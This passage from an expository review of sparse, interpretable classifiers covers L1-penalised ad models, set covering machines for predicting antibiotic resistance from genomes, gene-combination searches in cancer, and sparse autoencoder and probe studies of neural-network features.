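
The benchmark also gives another reason to doubt the dating-site figures. On data from the same site, with the same number of users, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.997 under either penalty. A similar classifier seems unlikely to be only 82.7% accurate on nearly balanced classes.

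De Cnudde and colleagues remark that practitioners often use an L1 penalty because their data are sparse, which confuses having sparse data with wanting a sparse model. A user may like only 170 of the 55,814 pages, but different users like different ones, so a model that covers all users may need weights for most of the pages.

### Sparsity that saves memory

Google used an L1 penalty to save memory, not to make its model easier to read. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that estimated how likely people were to click on an advertisement next to their search results. It was a logistic regression with billions of weights, although each example typically had only hundreds of non-zero features. Google copied the trained model to many data centres, and every non-zero weight took up memory in each of them.

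The system learned from a continuous stream of examples. Simply adding an L1 penalty to ordinary training of this kind almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, because the small adjustments keep moving it from one side of zero to the other. The method that Google used, called FTRL-Proximal, instead stores a number z for each feature, which builds up the evidence that the feature needs a weight. It then computes the weight from z as

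w = 0 if |z| ≤ λ, and otherwise w = −η(z − sign(z) × λ)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. This is soft-thresholding again, applied to the accumulated evidence. A feature that has shown little use so far has a weight of exactly zero, but z keeps a record of it, so the feature can enter the model later.

McMahan and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that ignored each feature until it had appeared a set number of times. To reach the same accuracy, the simpler method needed more than three times as many non-zero weights. Rare features were a large part of the problem. In some models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of examples.

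None of this was meant to make the model readable. If an L1 penalty removed 99.9% of a billion weights, a million would remain. The model would be technically sparse and take a thousandth of the memory, but no one could read it as a list of rules.

### Explaining one document at a time

When nobody can read the whole classifier, it may still be possible to explain one decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Managers want to know the risks before they use such a classifier, staff have to tell customers why it blocked a page, and developers need to find its mistakes. A list of weights for tens of thousands of words doesn't help explain the decision on a particular page, and extracted rules may not cover that page.

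Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words whose removal from the document changes the classifier's decision, where removing only some of them would not. In one of their examples, removing six words, including "adult", "enter" and "welcome", stops the classifier from labelling a page as adult content. Even "welcome" is a reasonable clue, because such sites often greet visitors with a notice that asks them to confirm that they are adults.

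For a linear classifier, a program can find the shortest explanation by sorting the words by how much they add to the score, then removing the largest contributors first until the decision changes. Sorting also finds the shortest sufficient reason. Finding every explanation is much harder, since even a user with 170 likes has about 1.1 billion possible sets of five likes. Martens and Provost use a search that tries the most promising sets first.

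These explanations differ from sufficient reasons because they identify features whose removal would change the decision. For the message with a link, a prize and urgent wording, "link AND prize" is a sufficient reason because it guarantees a flag, whatever else the message contains. Removing the link alone would prevent the flag.

Martens and Provost report that explanations often contain about a dozen words, a tiny number compared with the vocabulary. But a short explanation doesn't mean only a few words mattered. Suppose a page has 300 words that each add 0.1 points, for a total of 30. If the threshold is 25, we have to remove 51 words to change the decision. If the threshold is 30, removing any one word is enough, so the page has 300 explanations of one word each. The words contribute equally, so the choice of which one to show is arbitrary, as with the majority vote.

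The method also explains only why the classifier blocked a page. Removing words from a page that the classifier let through usually reveals nothing, because the page didn't contain enough evidence for blocking it. Someone who thinks the classifier should have blocked the page needs to know what evidence it missed, which Martens and Provost treat as a separate problem.

Explanations of single decisions can help developers find faults in past cases, but they don't guarantee that the model will classify the next page correctly. Martens and Provost say their method isn't intended for uses such as credit scoring, where regulators may require a lender to justify every possible decision before using a model. They say that only linear models with a few well-understood features are accepted in credit scoring, even where other models predict better.

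## Genome data, where short rules come from millions of features

A single gene, or even one changed letter of DNA, can make a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. This makes predicting resistance from genomes a good case for short rules. The data may have tens of millions of features, but the signal is often concentrated in a few of them.

The features are k-mers, sequences of k DNA letters. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible k-mers of length 31, a common choice for bacteria, but a program only needs those that occur in its training genomes. Each one gives two literals, "the genome contains this k-mer" and "the genome doesn't contain it". The more traditional approach aligns genomes and lists the single letters that differ. Alignment takes a lot of computing and can go wrong when bacteria have gained, lost or moved whole genes.

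### Adding one k-mer at a time

Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *The Set Covering Machine*, describe an algorithm that joins a few literals by OR or by AND. To build an OR that predicts resistance, it gives each literal a usefulness

U = (resistant genomes covered) − p × (susceptible genomes covered)

The penalty p is there because later literals can correct only one of the two kinds of mistake. If a literal misses a resistant genome, a later one may still cover it. But a susceptible genome that any literal covers stays classified as resistant whatever is added later, because one true literal is enough for that classification.

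The algorithm adds the most useful literal, sets aside every genome that literal covers and recalculates U for the rest. Suppose there are 100 resistant and 100 susceptible genomes, and p is 2.

| Literal | Round 1: resistant, susceptible | Round 1: U | Round 2: resistant, susceptible | Round 2: U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-mer A present | 70, 3 | 64 | already chosen | |
| k-mer B present | 75, 10 | 55 | 8, 8 | −8 |
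| k-mer C absent | 25, 0 | 25 | 22, 0 | 22 |

The algorithm picks A first. B covers more resistant genomes than A, but A already covers most of them, so B adds little in the second round and the algorithm picks C. If it stops here, the model is "resistant if A is present OR C is absent". This model misses 8 resistant genomes and wrongly includes 3 susceptible ones, an error of 5.5%.

The algorithm stops when it has covered all the resistant genomes or reached a limit on the number of literals. To build an AND, it swaps the classes and negates the literals.

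Finding the smallest set of literals that covers all the resistant genomes is NP-hard, but there is a limit on how many literals the greedy search needs. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor show that if r literals could cover n resistant genomes without covering any susceptible ones, the greedy search needs at most r × ln(n) literals when it isn't allowed to cover any susceptible genomes either. For 3 literals and 100 genomes, the limit is 13. It doesn't depend on the number of candidate literals.

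### Results for antibiotic resistance

In *Greedy Biomarker Discovery in the Genome with Applications to Antimicrobial Resistance*, Drouin, Giguère and colleagues (2015) applied the algorithm to whole bacterial genomes. They added a rule for ties, which are common when there are far more k-mers than genomes. When several literals are equally useful, the program picks the one with the fewest errors on all the training genomes, including those already set aside.

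*Predictive computational phenotyping and biomarker discovery using reference-free genome comparisons* (Drouin, Giguère and colleagues, 2016) followed with a larger test and a free program called Kover. The 17 data sets covered four species, with 111 to 556 genomes and 10 to 123 million k-mers each. The models used between one and five k-mers on average and had test errors below 10% on 12 of the 17 data sets. Training took at most two hours and used less than eight gigabytes of memory.

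A linear support vector machine with an L1 penalty used between 25 and 36,686 k-mers, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the short models. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in length, because Drouin and colleagues tuned the L1 models for accuracy rather than brevity. The L1 program also couldn't hold all the data in memory, so it selected from only the million k-mers most strongly associated with resistance. A support vector machine that could use every k-mer did worse than the short models on all 17 data sets. For resistance to isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, its error was 11.7%, compared with 2.1% for a model with a single k-mer.

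*Interpretable genotype-to-phenotype classifiers with performance guarantees* (Drouin, Letarte and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 107 data sets covering 12 species and 56 antibiotics. About three quarters of the models were more than 90% accurate. Some data sets have few resistant or few susceptible genomes, which makes high accuracy easier to reach, so the researchers chose a more balanced one from each species for a detailed comparison. The table shows seven of these twelve, with the average number of k-mers per model in brackets.

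| Species and drug | Genomes | k-mers in data | Set covering machine | L1 logistic regression | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M. tuberculosis*, isoniazid | 5,022 | 12 million | 96.3% (4.5) | 96.2% (2,242) | 65.8% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, gentamicin | 2,107 | 70 million | 95.0% (3.9) | 95.2% (7,607) | 57.1% |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin/clavulanic acid | 1,524 | 48 million | 81.8% (4.6) | 79.2% (3,727) | 69.7% |
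| *A. baumannii*, imipenem | 499 | 42 million | 84.9% (2.7) | 88.0% (3,981) | 64.4% |
| *P. aeruginosa*, levofloxacin | 491 | 43 million | 93.9% (1.2) | 93.7% (88) | 58.8% |
| *C. difficile*, moxifloxacin | 462 | 20 million | 98.2% (1.0) | 95.7% (122) | 59.9% |
| *E. faecium*, vancomycin | 134 | 10 million | 100% (1.0) | 100% (142) | 58.8% |

Many of the selected k-mers lie in genes already known to cause resistance. The 2016 isoniazid model contains one literal, the absence of the normal sequence at a specific spot in the gene *katG*. This gene makes the enzyme that turns isoniazid into its toxic form. Four mutations at that spot cause resistance, and the literal covers them all because each removes the normal sequence.

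The 2016 paper doesn't count the matches over all 17 models, but it describes six in detail, which may not be typical of the rest. These six contain nine different literals. Six literals point to a known resistance gene or to a piece of mobile DNA that carries one, and a seventh lies close to a gene of a kind associated with resistance. The eighth is in a gene whose role is still unconfirmed, and the ninth is in a gene related to resistance to a different drug.

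Another group used Kover on *Salmonella* from agriculture. *Identification of Primary Antimicrobial Resistance Drivers in Agricultural Nontyphoidal Salmonella enterica Serovars* reports that the Kover models for seven antibiotics did only slightly worse than logistic regression, and that most of the k-mers in their rules again mapped to known resistance genes.

### Why so few k-mers can generalise

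A search through millions of candidates usually turns up lucky matches, but each extra genome makes them rarer. If half of the genomes are resistant, each one halves the chance that an irrelevant k-mer matches every label. With 100 million k-mers, there are 200 million literals, because a rule can test for either the presence or the absence of each k-mer. Once there are 28 independent genomes, we would expect fewer than one of these literals to match every label by luck. Several hundred genomes are therefore enough to make a lucky fit unlikely for a model that contains a few k-mers and makes a few errors. They are not enough for a model with hundreds of freely chosen k-mers, because each added k-mer multiplies the number of possible models.

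Drouin and colleagues make this precise with a sample-compression bound, which extends one by Marchand and Shawe-Taylor. Suppose we want to describe a model to someone who already has the training genomes. We can name a few genomes that contain the model's k-mers and give the position where each k-mer starts. The fewer models we can describe this way, the less likely it is that one of them fits the data by luck. With a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, the error on new genomes is at most

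1 − exp(−B / (m − z − r))

where B = ln C(m, z) + ln C(m − z, r) + h × ln(2N) + Ω

Here m is the number of training genomes, z is the number we have to name, and r is the number of errors on the others. C(m, z) is the number of ways to choose z genomes out of m. h is the number of k-mers in the model, and N is the total number of letters in the named genomes. The factor 2 allows for "present" and "absent". Ω depends on the confidence level and grows slowly with h, z and r.

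For 400 genomes of 4 million letters each, a model with one k-mer and no training errors has an error bound of 7% at 95% confidence. With two k-mers from different genomes, the bound is 13%, and with ten it is 46%. Eight training errors raise the bound for one k-mer to 17%. These bounds are loose compared with the test errors, but they show how quickly extra k-mers weaken the guarantee.

The length k doesn't appear in the bound. If we counted all possible k-mers instead, the bound for one k-mer and no errors would be 11% for k = 31 and 28% for k = 91. Drouin and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they let cross-validation choose k from values between 15 and 91.

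The bound can also replace cross-validation for choosing p and the limit on length. The program then trains once for each setting instead of ten times. In the 2019 tests, this gave similar accuracy with fewer k-mers. For *A. baumannii*, the average number of k-mers fell from 10.6 to 2.7, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

### One model, many wordings

Neighbouring k-mers overlap, so changing one letter affects up to 31 of them. K-mers from the same gene also tend to be present or absent together. After the tie-break, many literals often still fit the training genomes equally well, so Kover picks one at random and reports the others as equivalent.

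The list of equivalents is more informative than the chosen k-mer. In a model for resistance to kanamycin, another tuberculosis drug, 31 equivalent k-mers all overlap at one letter, which identifies a known mutation. A literal for the gene *ermB* has 616 equivalents spread over the gene, which suggests that bacteria become resistant by acquiring the whole gene. We could write a model with one literal of each kind in 19,096 ways, but a reader would only have to understand two changes in the DNA.

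Equivalent k-mers don't always come from the same gene. In a model for resistance to meropenem in *K. pneumoniae*, 1,497 equivalent k-mers cover two neighbouring genes. One gene makes an enzyme that breaks down meropenem, and the other protects against an anti-cancer drug. The bacteria usually carry both, so these data can't separate their effects on resistance. In the *Salmonella* study, 12.1% of the k-mers in one model mapped to *sugE*, a gene that isn't specific to antibiotic resistance.

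A short model may also leave out relevant genes. To separate highly penicillin-resistant bacteria from susceptible ones, Kover selected a k-mer in the gene *pbp1a*, and the error was 1.3%. When Drouin and colleagues deleted all k-mers in that gene from the data, Kover selected *pbp2b* instead, and the error rose to 1.7%. Both genes contribute to high resistance, but either is enough to predict it.

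One remedy is to merge k-mers that always occur together into longer sequences, called unitigs. In *Interpreting k-mer–based signatures for antibiotic resistance prediction*, Jaillard, Palmieri and colleagues (2020) also propose a way to handle correlated k-mers in weighted linear models, so that those models are concise too.

### Resistance to other drugs, and ancestry

A k-mer can predict resistance without contributing to it. Kover produced the same model for streptomycin and isoniazid, although the two drugs work differently. In the streptomycin data, 95.6% of the tuberculosis bacteria had the same label for both drugs, perhaps because patients had received both.

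Drouin and colleagues suggest testing each literal by engineering bacteria with the corresponding change. If the change doesn't cause resistance, they suggest deleting the k-mer and its equivalents from the data and training again. For streptomycin, they relied on published research instead of experiments, and took six rounds to reach *rpsL*, a gene known to cause resistance. For a new drug, each round would require laboratory work. The procedure is feasible because each model has only a few k-mers to check, rather than thousands.

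Ancestry causes a similar problem. Bacteria mostly inherit their genomes whole, so if a resistant strain spreads, its descendants share thousands of k-mers unrelated to resistance as well as the cause of it. Yu, Wheeler and Barquist (2025) studied this with more than 24,000 genomes from five species in *Biased sampling driven by bacterial population structure confounds machine learning prediction*. They divided each species into clades, or branches of its family tree, left one clade's resistant members out of the training data, and tested the model on resistant and susceptible members of that clade. The models labelled too many of these genomes susceptible, which suggests the models had learned to recognise the clade. Adding all the other clades to the training data improved the results but didn't remove the bias.

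Yu and colleagues used large collections of decision trees rather than the set covering machine, and their main features were single-letter differences and whole genes. But the set covering machine has no safeguard against ancestry either. Drouin and colleagues split their genomes at random, so close relatives could end up in both the training and test data, and the reported accuracy may be too optimistic for unfamiliar strains. The sample-compression bound has the same weakness because it assumes that the genomes are independent.

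Yu and colleagues recommend testing on whole clades that the model hasn't seen. *Quantitative prediction of disinfectant tolerance in Listeria monocytogenes using whole genome sequencing* (2025) kept related genomes together in cross-validation for this reason, but noted that researchers haven't agreed on a solution. A 2026 review, *Data heterogeneity and algorithmic bias in AI-based antimicrobial resistance prediction*, still lists ancestry among the main sources of bias. A marker of ancestry may predict well enough for monitoring familiar strains, but it doesn't reliably identify causes and fails when a previously susceptible lineage becomes resistant.

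### When a few k-mers are not enough

Short models hardly worked on some of the 2016 data sets. For pyrazinamide, the error was 31.8%, compared with 34.7% for giving every genome the same answer. Longer models did no better there, so the length of the rules can't be the only reason. Drouin and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poor sequencing data, too few genomes or factors outside the genome.

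The *A. baumannii* data are a clearer case of rules that are too short. L1 logistic regression was about three percentage points more accurate than the set covering machine, and L2 logistic regression was slightly better still. We would expect this if many parts of the genome each contributed a little to the trait. Human height is an extreme example, since thousands of variants contribute to it, and there is no reason to expect a model with three k-mers to predict it well.

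A set covering machine is also limited to using only ORs or only ANDs, while a decision tree can mix them. In the 2019 comparison, trees used slightly more k-mers on five of the twelve data sets but were no more accurate overall.

### Searching for combinations of genes in cancer

Cancer research needs conjunctions of several genes because, according to one theory, a tumour develops only when several genes have mutated. Estimates range from two to nine. Researchers therefore look for rules such as "if genes A, B and C are all mutated, the sample is from a tumour". With 19,411 genes, there are about 1.2 × 10¹² combinations of three and 2 × 10²⁶ of seven. Earlier projects used supercomputers for the search, and one used nearly 150,000 processor cores to search combinations of up to four genes.

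Willemsen, Abeywickrama and Anandakrishnan (2026), in *Identifying Multi-Hit Cancer Drivers Without Massive Parallelization*, replaced this with column generation on an ordinary processor. Their program chooses up to ten combinations to maximise the number of tumours covered minus the number of times a combination covers a normal sample. It proved its solution optimal for more than half of the test problems.

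The slow step was the search for a new combination that would improve the solution. In a follow-up, Willemsen, Ho and Abeywickrama (2026) reported an exact search that usually takes seconds. It adds one gene at a time and, like other exact searches for conjunctions, discards a branch when the dual values of the tumours still covered add up to too little to beat the best combination so far. Combining this search with branch and bound gave the first method guaranteed to find the best set of combinations, given enough time. The largest problem it solved to optimality within five minutes had 496 samples.

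They also tried a very simple method, which draws 100,000 random combinations of frequently mutated genes and greedily adds at most ten of them to the model. The table compares it with a supercomputer method and with the stronger column-generation method from the first paper. The scores are Matthews correlations on test data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Cancer | Genes per combination | Supercomputer | Column generation | Simple method |
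|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 2–3 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Breast | 3 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Breast | 6–7 | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.603 |
| Prostate | 6–7 | 0.436 | 0.571 | 0.511 |
| Prostate | 7 | 0.487 | 0.692 | 0.390 |

The simple method matches the others on short combinations and falls behind on most of the longer ones. For breast cancer, all three methods predict worse when they have to use six or seven genes. Willemsen and colleagues give no test scores for the solutions their exact method proved optimal, so it isn't clear whether those solutions predict better.

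The simple method's good scores also make the selected genes harder to interpret. If combinations drawn at random from frequently mutated genes can separate tumours from normal samples this well, a high score is weak evidence that the genes in a combination cause cancer together.

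## Sparse classifiers and rules over a neural network's features

A filter that uses words as features may need weights for "prize", "winner", "reward", "gift card" and hundreds of others that each matter a little. A neural network trained on messages may learn a single feature that is active for all of them. A classifier over the network's features could then be much shorter than one over words. But these features don't come with names, so people have to work out what each one means, and they may get it wrong.

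Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The last layer is usually a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, so sparsity penalties work there as they do on raw features.

### Thinning out the last layer

Wong, Santurkar and Madry did this in 2021 for networks that classify images and text. They left the rest of the trained network alone and replaced only its last layer:

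1. They recorded the activations that feed into the last layer for every training example, and rescaled them to the same spread.
2. They fitted a linear classifier with an elastic net penalty to these activations, repeating this for a long series of penalties from strong to weak.
3. From this series, they picked a sparse classifier that was nearly as accurate as the original layer.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a sparse classifier using about 20 of the network's 2,048 features per class lost at most a few percentage points of accuracy. A person can look through 20 features to see why the network recognises one class, but the whole layer still has about 20,000 weights, which is far too many to read.

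Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predict a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then compute the class from these concepts alone. If the last layer is sparse, each class's score is a short weighted sum of named concepts.

High accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful. Suppose a network supplies 500 activations, and each concept's score is a weighted sum of them. If there are 500 concepts with linearly independent weight vectors, we can recover all the activations from the scores by solving a system of linear equations. We can then rewrite any linear classifier over the activations as one over the concept scores, with the same accuracy. This works even if the weights are random and the concepts' names are made up.

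Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed in 2024 that researchers compare concept bottlenecks at a fixed average number of concepts per class, such as five. They chose a small number because random sums of the network's features would then lose most of the information, which makes high accuracy better evidence that the concepts suit the task.

### Splitting activations into latents

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts in advance. Without one, we could try to use the network's neurons, the units that produce the activations, as features. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because networks store more concepts than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept changes them in a different direction:

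| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A negative activation of neuron 1 alone could mean B or C, but the pair of activations (−1, 1.74) is exactly twice the pair for B.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of such directions from a large number of activations, without any labels. Each entry is called a latent. For every input, one part of the autoencoder works out how active each latent is, and another part adds up the directions in these proportions to rebuild the activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual form of the training cost. With an L1 penalty, it is

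‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

averaged over the inputs. Here h is the list of activations, z lists how active each latent is, D holds the directions, and b is a constant. The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second favours using few latents. In the example, A + 3B + C gives the same activations as 2B, because the three directions cancel out, but it adds 5λ to the cost instead of 2λ. An L1 penalty also makes the latents less active than they should be, just as it shrinks a classifier's weights. Many newer autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero.

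Sparse data from the autoencoder doesn't guarantee a sparse model. If 32 of 16,384 latents are active at a time, the average coverage is 0.2%, about the same as for Facebook likes. A classifier over the latents may still need thousands of weights.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two further problems for rules over latents, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a dictionary may divide one concept among several latents, such as "link to a shop" and "link to a bank", so a rule about links needs all of them. In absorption, a specialised latent may take over part of a broader one. For example, the latent for links might stay inactive whenever the latent for bank links is active, so the literal "the link latent is inactive" would be true of some messages that contain a link.

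### Sparse probes on 113 tasks

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes work better on latents than on activations. They collected 113 two-class data sets for tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, at the last token (a word or part of a word).

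Their SAE probes used dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they ranked the latents by the difference between their average activity in the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with five methods that use the activations directly, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty and a small neural network.

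Someone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test result will often find one that beats other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on held-out validation data for each task, then measured only that method on test data. They compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes made the average result slightly worse.

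Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to be more useful in difficult conditions, and tried four kinds:

| Condition | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples in the positive class |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shift | Test examples changed in language or wording, on 8 data sets |

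Validation data are a poor guide to test data under label noise and shift, so for those conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe with ordinary logistic regression. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement under any of the four conditions, and they often performed worse under shift. With only a handful of examples, some of the 16 latents chosen from 16,000 may match the labels by chance, which may partly explain why SAE probes didn't help when data were scarce.

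A latent with a sensible meaning can still fail under distribution shift. One latent for mentions of living rooms recognised English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't respond to the French phrase.

Increasing the dictionary size from 16,000 latents to a million didn't improve the probes, and the smallest dictionaries did slightly better on average. Probes did improve when the dictionary had more latents active at a time, and when the probes used 128 latents rather than 16, but both changes make the result harder to read. Newer autoencoder designs seemed to help a little, but the trend over eight designs was not statistically significant.

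These results concern accuracy, and an SAE probe with 16 latents might still be worth using because it is short. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into this, and found that a latent that separated human texts from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation. Through it they found a fault in the data, in which the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop while many of the human ones ended in a space. They later found that they could have discovered this with ordinary logistic regression, by running it over a large collection of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

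Another latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences. It disagreed with many labels in a standard data set on grammar, and a majority vote of three large language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which matched it more often than ordinary logistic regression. There are only two classes, so any classifier that follows the labels less closely will match the vote more often on these sentences. The result therefore doesn't establish that short models have an advantage from having less room to learn mistakes in the labels. Over all the sentences, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

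### Why other studies found an advantage

A 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary ones on a single data set. Instead of using only the last token, it took each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same and saw how much the result depended on the competing method:

| SAE probes | Compared with | Share of data sets on which SAE probes won |
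|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Ordinary methods on the last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activity in the text | Ordinary methods on the last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last-token methods and a probe that learns which tokens to weigh | 8.7% |

The three percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 data sets, although the paper mentions 60 data sets for the tests on whole texts. Either way, the differences come from a few data sets.

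Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on several safety-related data sets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, those SAE probes used the entire dictionary, with latents combined across the whole text and turned into yes/no features, while the ordinary probes saw only one token. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that the choice of baseline matters, but add that both studies combined tokens, so this step alone can't explain the disagreement. They say that finding the cause would require matching the models, data, selected features and classifiers. The positive result is of limited help to anyone who wants short rules, because a probe over an entire dictionary has far too many features to read.

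A different approach trains the dictionary for one task. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, describe a method called ClassifSAE. It starts from a language model that already sorts texts into classes, and trains three things at once:

- An autoencoder learns to rebuild the model's activations for each text.
- A small classifier learns to predict the model's answer from only some of the latents, which pushes the information relevant to the task into those latents.
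- A penalty applies to any latent that is active for more than 10% of the texts, which discourages latents that respond to nearly everything.

Le Bail and colleagues tested this on seven models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters and on four data sets of news, film reviews and tweets. They allowed every method 20 latents or concepts. To check whether the 20 latents carry enough information, they rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, ran the rest of the network on them and compared its answer with the original. Averaged over the four data sets, the answer stayed the same for 95.9% to 98.4% of texts, depending on the model.

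This is easier than it sounds because the activations come from near the end of the network, after most of its computation, and none of the tasks has more than four classes. A much older method, independent component analysis, kept between 93.6% and 99.8% of the answers with 20 components, although every component was active for every text. ClassifSAE's advantage is that each latent is active for only about a tenth of the texts, so a reader has about two to consider per text instead of 20. But in this test the network's remaining layers turn the latents into an answer, so it doesn't measure how well a person could predict the answer from a short rule.

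Removing a latent from the texts in which it was active changed the model's answer in 10% to 18% of cases on average. A competing method, HI-Concept, trains its concepts specifically to affect the model's answer. Its figures ranged from 7% to 34%, but its concepts were active in 39% to 62% of texts.

### Features that a decision does not use

A latent can describe an input correctly and still play no part in the network's decision. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the IceCube detector. The network summarises each event in 256 activations, and its last part computes the direction from these alone. The researchers trained an autoencoder on these activations, with 1,024 latents, about 16 of them active per event.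 Rebuilding the activations from the latents changed the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when they replaced the activations with their mean.

Latents are easier to interpret in physics than in text because physicists can compare them with measured quantities. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found latents that track event brightness, signal quality and detector geometry. They repeated the search with independently trained dictionaries to make sure the findings didn't depend on one training run.

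But removing or overwriting these latents, individually or in groups, barely changed the predicted direction. The prediction was most sensitive to a different direction in activation space, which had no simple physical meaning. A rule built from the named latents would therefore have poorly explained how the network predicts direction, even if the latents matched the physics well.

The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to estimate the error in the predicted direction. This output did depend on the latents for signal quality and brightness. The latents that belong in a rule therefore depend on the decision it explains, and a list of what the activations contain isn't enough to find them.

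### Rules over thresholded neurons

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, skip the autoencoder and turn neurons directly into yes/no conditions. For each neuron, a program looks for the threshold t that maximises

(share of the class at or above t) + (share of the other classes below t)

A useless threshold scores 1 and a perfect one scores 2. The program keeps the best neurons for each class. It turns every combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs in the class into a conjunction, and joins these conjunctions with OR to form a rule set. Ten neurons can produce up to 1,024 combinations, so a decision tree then condenses the rules.

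On a data set of telescope recordings with ten measurements each, this gave 6 rules that agreed with the network on 90.8% of cases. ECLAIRE, which extracts rules layer by layer, produced 392 rules that agreed on 87.4%. CGXPLAIN, a later method of the same kind, produced about 7 rules that agreed on 91.5%.

Geng and colleagues also claim that NEUROLOGIC's rules are much shorter than ECLAIRE's, but their figures don't seem comparable. They list an average of 1,513 conditions per rule for ECLAIRE, which is implausible with ten measurements. If this is the total for all 392 rules, the average is 3.9, close to NEUROLOGIC's 3.6.

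The rules refer to neurons, so another step is needed to connect each neuron to the input. For text, the program hides one keyword at a time and checks whether the neuron's activation falls below its threshold. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may therefore get a long list of keywords.

### Sixteen named readouts

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, use conditions that come with a name. They fine-tuned small language models to classify texts, which means that they continued the models' training on labelled examples, and then looked for short rules that reproduce the classifiers' decisions. Their method, also called J-Miner, has four steps:

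1. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates activations inside the model into scores for the words in its vocabulary. To do this, it uses an estimate of how changes in each layer affect the last one, averaged over text from Wikipedia. For every token of a message and every layer in roughly the last two fifths of the network, the program keeps the three words with the highest scores.
2. Each of these words becomes a yes/no variable for the whole message, which is active if the word came up at any token and layer. The program leaves out the names of the classes, words from the instructions and variables with a coverage below 3%.
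3. It ranks the variables by how much more often they are active in one predicted class than in the other.
4. It keeps the top 16 and fits either a scorecard, whose weights aren't whole numbers, or a logical rule with at most five literals joined by AND and OR.

Suppose "cash" is active for 80% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 10% of the others, a gap of 0.7. The best rule using only this variable is right for 80% of one class and 90% of the other, or 85% on average. In general, this average is (1 + gap) / 2, so the ranking puts the best single variables first. NEUROLOGIC uses the same quantity, apart from a constant, to choose thresholds.

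In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "bad", "worse" and "amazing" were all active. The word "soooo" activated "amazing". The scorecard gives "amazing" a positive weight, but the negative weights on "bad" and "worse" outweigh it. The logical rule can label a tweet positive only if "bad" and "worse" are both inactive. The scorecard and the rule therefore both label the tweet negative, as the classifier does.

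The table shows fidelity on test cases for a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. For comparison, Gao and colleagues built scorecards in the same way from 16 words that occur in the text.

| Task | Constant answer | 16 literal words | 1 variable | Up to 5 literals | 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formal or informal | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
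| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% |

One variable does better on average than 16 literal words. The logical rules are short enough to read at a glance. Their average fidelity is less than three percentage points below that of the scorecards, but the gap is about six points for film reviews and sarcasm. For sarcasm, even 64 variables reach only 82.8%. By the agreement formula for diffuse signals, the 75.0% reached by 16 variables would mean they account for about half the variance in the classifier's score.

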